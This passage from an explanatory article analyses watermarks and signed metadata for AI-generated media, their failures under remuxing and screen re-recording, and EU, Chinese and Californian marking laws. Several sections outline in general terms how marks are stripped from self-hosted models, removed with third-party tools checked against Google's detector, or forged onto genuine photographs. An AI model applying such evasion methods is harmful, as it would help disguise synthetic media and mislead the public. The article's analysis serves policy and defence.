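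They also remuxed a few clips, a routine operation that copies a video into a new file without recompressing the picture. Afterwards, none of the three Seedance clips or the one FLUX.3 clip passed verification, even when the researchers told the software to keep the metadata. The Chinese metadata survived only with that instruction. The samples are tiny, but the result fits how the formats work.

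### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

Separate programs check the manifest and the watermark, so both checks can pass even when the two contradict each other. Suppose someone generates a picture with a hidden AI mark, deletes its manifest and opens it in an editing program that signs a new one. The new manifest may not mention AI, and its signature and hash will be valid, but a detector will still find the AI mark. An attacker could also create the opposite conflict by adding a forged AI mark to a photograph and leaving its signed record retrievable online. The TokenRhythm paper cites research on such mismatches under the name "manifest–watermark desynchronisation".

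A mismatch between a file's manifest and its mark doesn't prove that anyone lied. If an editor puts a marked AI clip behind a real interview and signs the finished film, the manifest can correctly name the editing program while the mark correctly identifies the background as AI-generated. Someone still has to find out which part of the file each signal describes.

For suspected forgeries, *SynthID-Image* proposes accepting a mark only if the picture also matches a fingerprint in the provider's database. A forged mark on a news photograph would fail this test, because the provider never generated that photograph. But the database grows with every new picture, which leads to more false matches. The paper therefore suggests keeping fingerprints only for a limited time, which would leave the provider unable to confirm a real mark on an AI-generated fake that resurfaces years later.

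### Models that people run themselves

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can delete the marking step if it is separate from the model. Tech Newsday reports that many such models produce unmarked content even without this change.

Developers can make the mark harder to leave out. Stable Signature, for example, retrains the last part of an image generator, the network that turns its internal representation into a picture, so that every picture carries the mark. To generate pictures without it, a user would have to retrain or replace that network, which takes more skill than deleting a line of code but doesn't require the developer's help.

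When a watermark's software is public, anyone who has the detecting network can easily remove the mark. Google's paper *SynthID-Image* therefore treats removal as a less relevant threat in that setting and focuses more on forgery, which a provider can make harder by deriving the payload from a private key.

People also attack marks whose software is private. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, reports that internet users have built tools that they say remove SynthID. Their word alone is weak evidence, but since October anyone can test a tool by uploading its output to Google's detector. Google limits the number of checks per day, which makes it harder to develop a new attack this way, but a person who wants to remove the mark from one video needs only a few.

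### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect them as artificial. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for cost and the state of the art. The Act does not specify a technique or a minimum detection rate.

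According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply with the marking duty from the start, while the Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, gave older systems until 2 December. Most of the generators that people have used so far are older systems. The delay covers only the marking duty, and people who publish deepfakes have had to label them since August, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

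The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives providers a more detailed way to comply. It is voluntary, and signing it does not conclusively prove compliance. For audio, images and video, signatories generally commit to using both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They may add fingerprints or logs of their output, but these are not enough on their own.

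Signatories must also offer a free detector that can still read older marks after an upgrade. The media, fact-checkers and independent researchers get free access with no limit on volume. A signatory whose public site bans bulk checks, as Google's does, would need to give these groups another means of access. Outsiders could then measure false-positive rates on millions of files.

A platform that receives an unknown clip also has to work out which company's detector to use. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make this easier. One option is a publicly readable signpost in the file that identifies the right detector. Others are a shared detector and a common interface that passes queries on. A signpost would have to survive camera recording as well as the mark does, or the platform would have to try every detector.

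### Whether anyone tests for re-recording

The European Code requires marks to survive the "analogue hole", and its examples include "audio playback and recording" and "screen camcording". This goes further than the studios' cinema specification, which lists many kinds of damage but does not mention cameras or microphones. Under the Code, signatories should also assess deliberate attacks, including removal, regeneration and copying a mark onto other content.

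The Code doesn't specify a camera, distance, viewing angle, clip length or success rate for tests that film a screen. The film studios at least fixed the payload, the recording time and the permitted changes in speed. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their marks against internal benchmarks and industry practice, and regulators can ask for the documentation. The Code calls for realistic test conditions, but a provider could film a bright monitor from straight ahead with a good phone and report a high score. A competitor that filmed from the side of a dim room would score lower even if its mark were better.

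Under the Code, metadata and watermark count together, so one can make up for weaknesses in the other. Re-recording removes the metadata, so only the watermark can still identify the content as AI-generated, unless the provider also keeps fingerprints.

The phrase "technically feasible" leaves room for argument. A provider that uses AudioSeal could argue that surviving re-recording is not yet feasible, and a regulator could point to Timbre, which survived it at 2.5 metres. The provider might then object that Timbre carries a shorter message. Without an agreed test, the dispute would be hard to settle.

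China's standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies what the metadata must contain, and the accompanying rules impose duties on services that generate or distribute content. In the TokenRhythm clips, the metadata named the producer and gave each clip its own number, but the researchers could not check its integrity without keys from the companies. Testing whether such metadata survives re-recording would be pointless, because re-recording a clip does not copy its metadata. China also requires visible or audible labels in many cases, which can survive re-recording if nobody crops or cuts them out.

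California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers AI generators with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment set its starting date at 2 August 2026. Providers must offer a free public detector and put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure must be extremely difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. The Act does not prescribe a re-recording test, so a court or regulator would have to decide whether a mark that disappears when someone films a screen meets that standard.

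### Verance's provenance mark

The European Code lets providers use marks and detectors from outside suppliers, but they remain responsible for the result. This could create a market for companies with experience in watermarking films and television. Verance, the maker of Cinavia, now sells Verance Authentication, which it presents as a response to AI-generated content and disinformation.

Verance's description suggests that the product mainly helps publishers show that their own material is authentic. A broadcaster would mark genuine content so that viewers can trust it, whereas an AI provider marks synthetic content so that people can recognise it. Viewers could learn little from a missing mark, because most genuine recordings would not have one. A forger would gain more from copying the mark than from removing it, so resistance to forgery would matter more than it did for Cinavia.

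Verance has an advantage over suppliers that start from nothing because its watermark is already part of ATSC 3.0, the American standard for next-generation television. Broadcasters can use the watermark to measure audiences and add interactive features. Cinavia reached Blu-ray players because a licence required manufacturers to include a detector, and Verance would need a similar commitment from phone makers or social platforms for viewers to see its authentication results outside television. Its home page gives no source for the claim that up to 90% of online content may be artificial by 2026, and no figures for how well the new mark survives re-recording.
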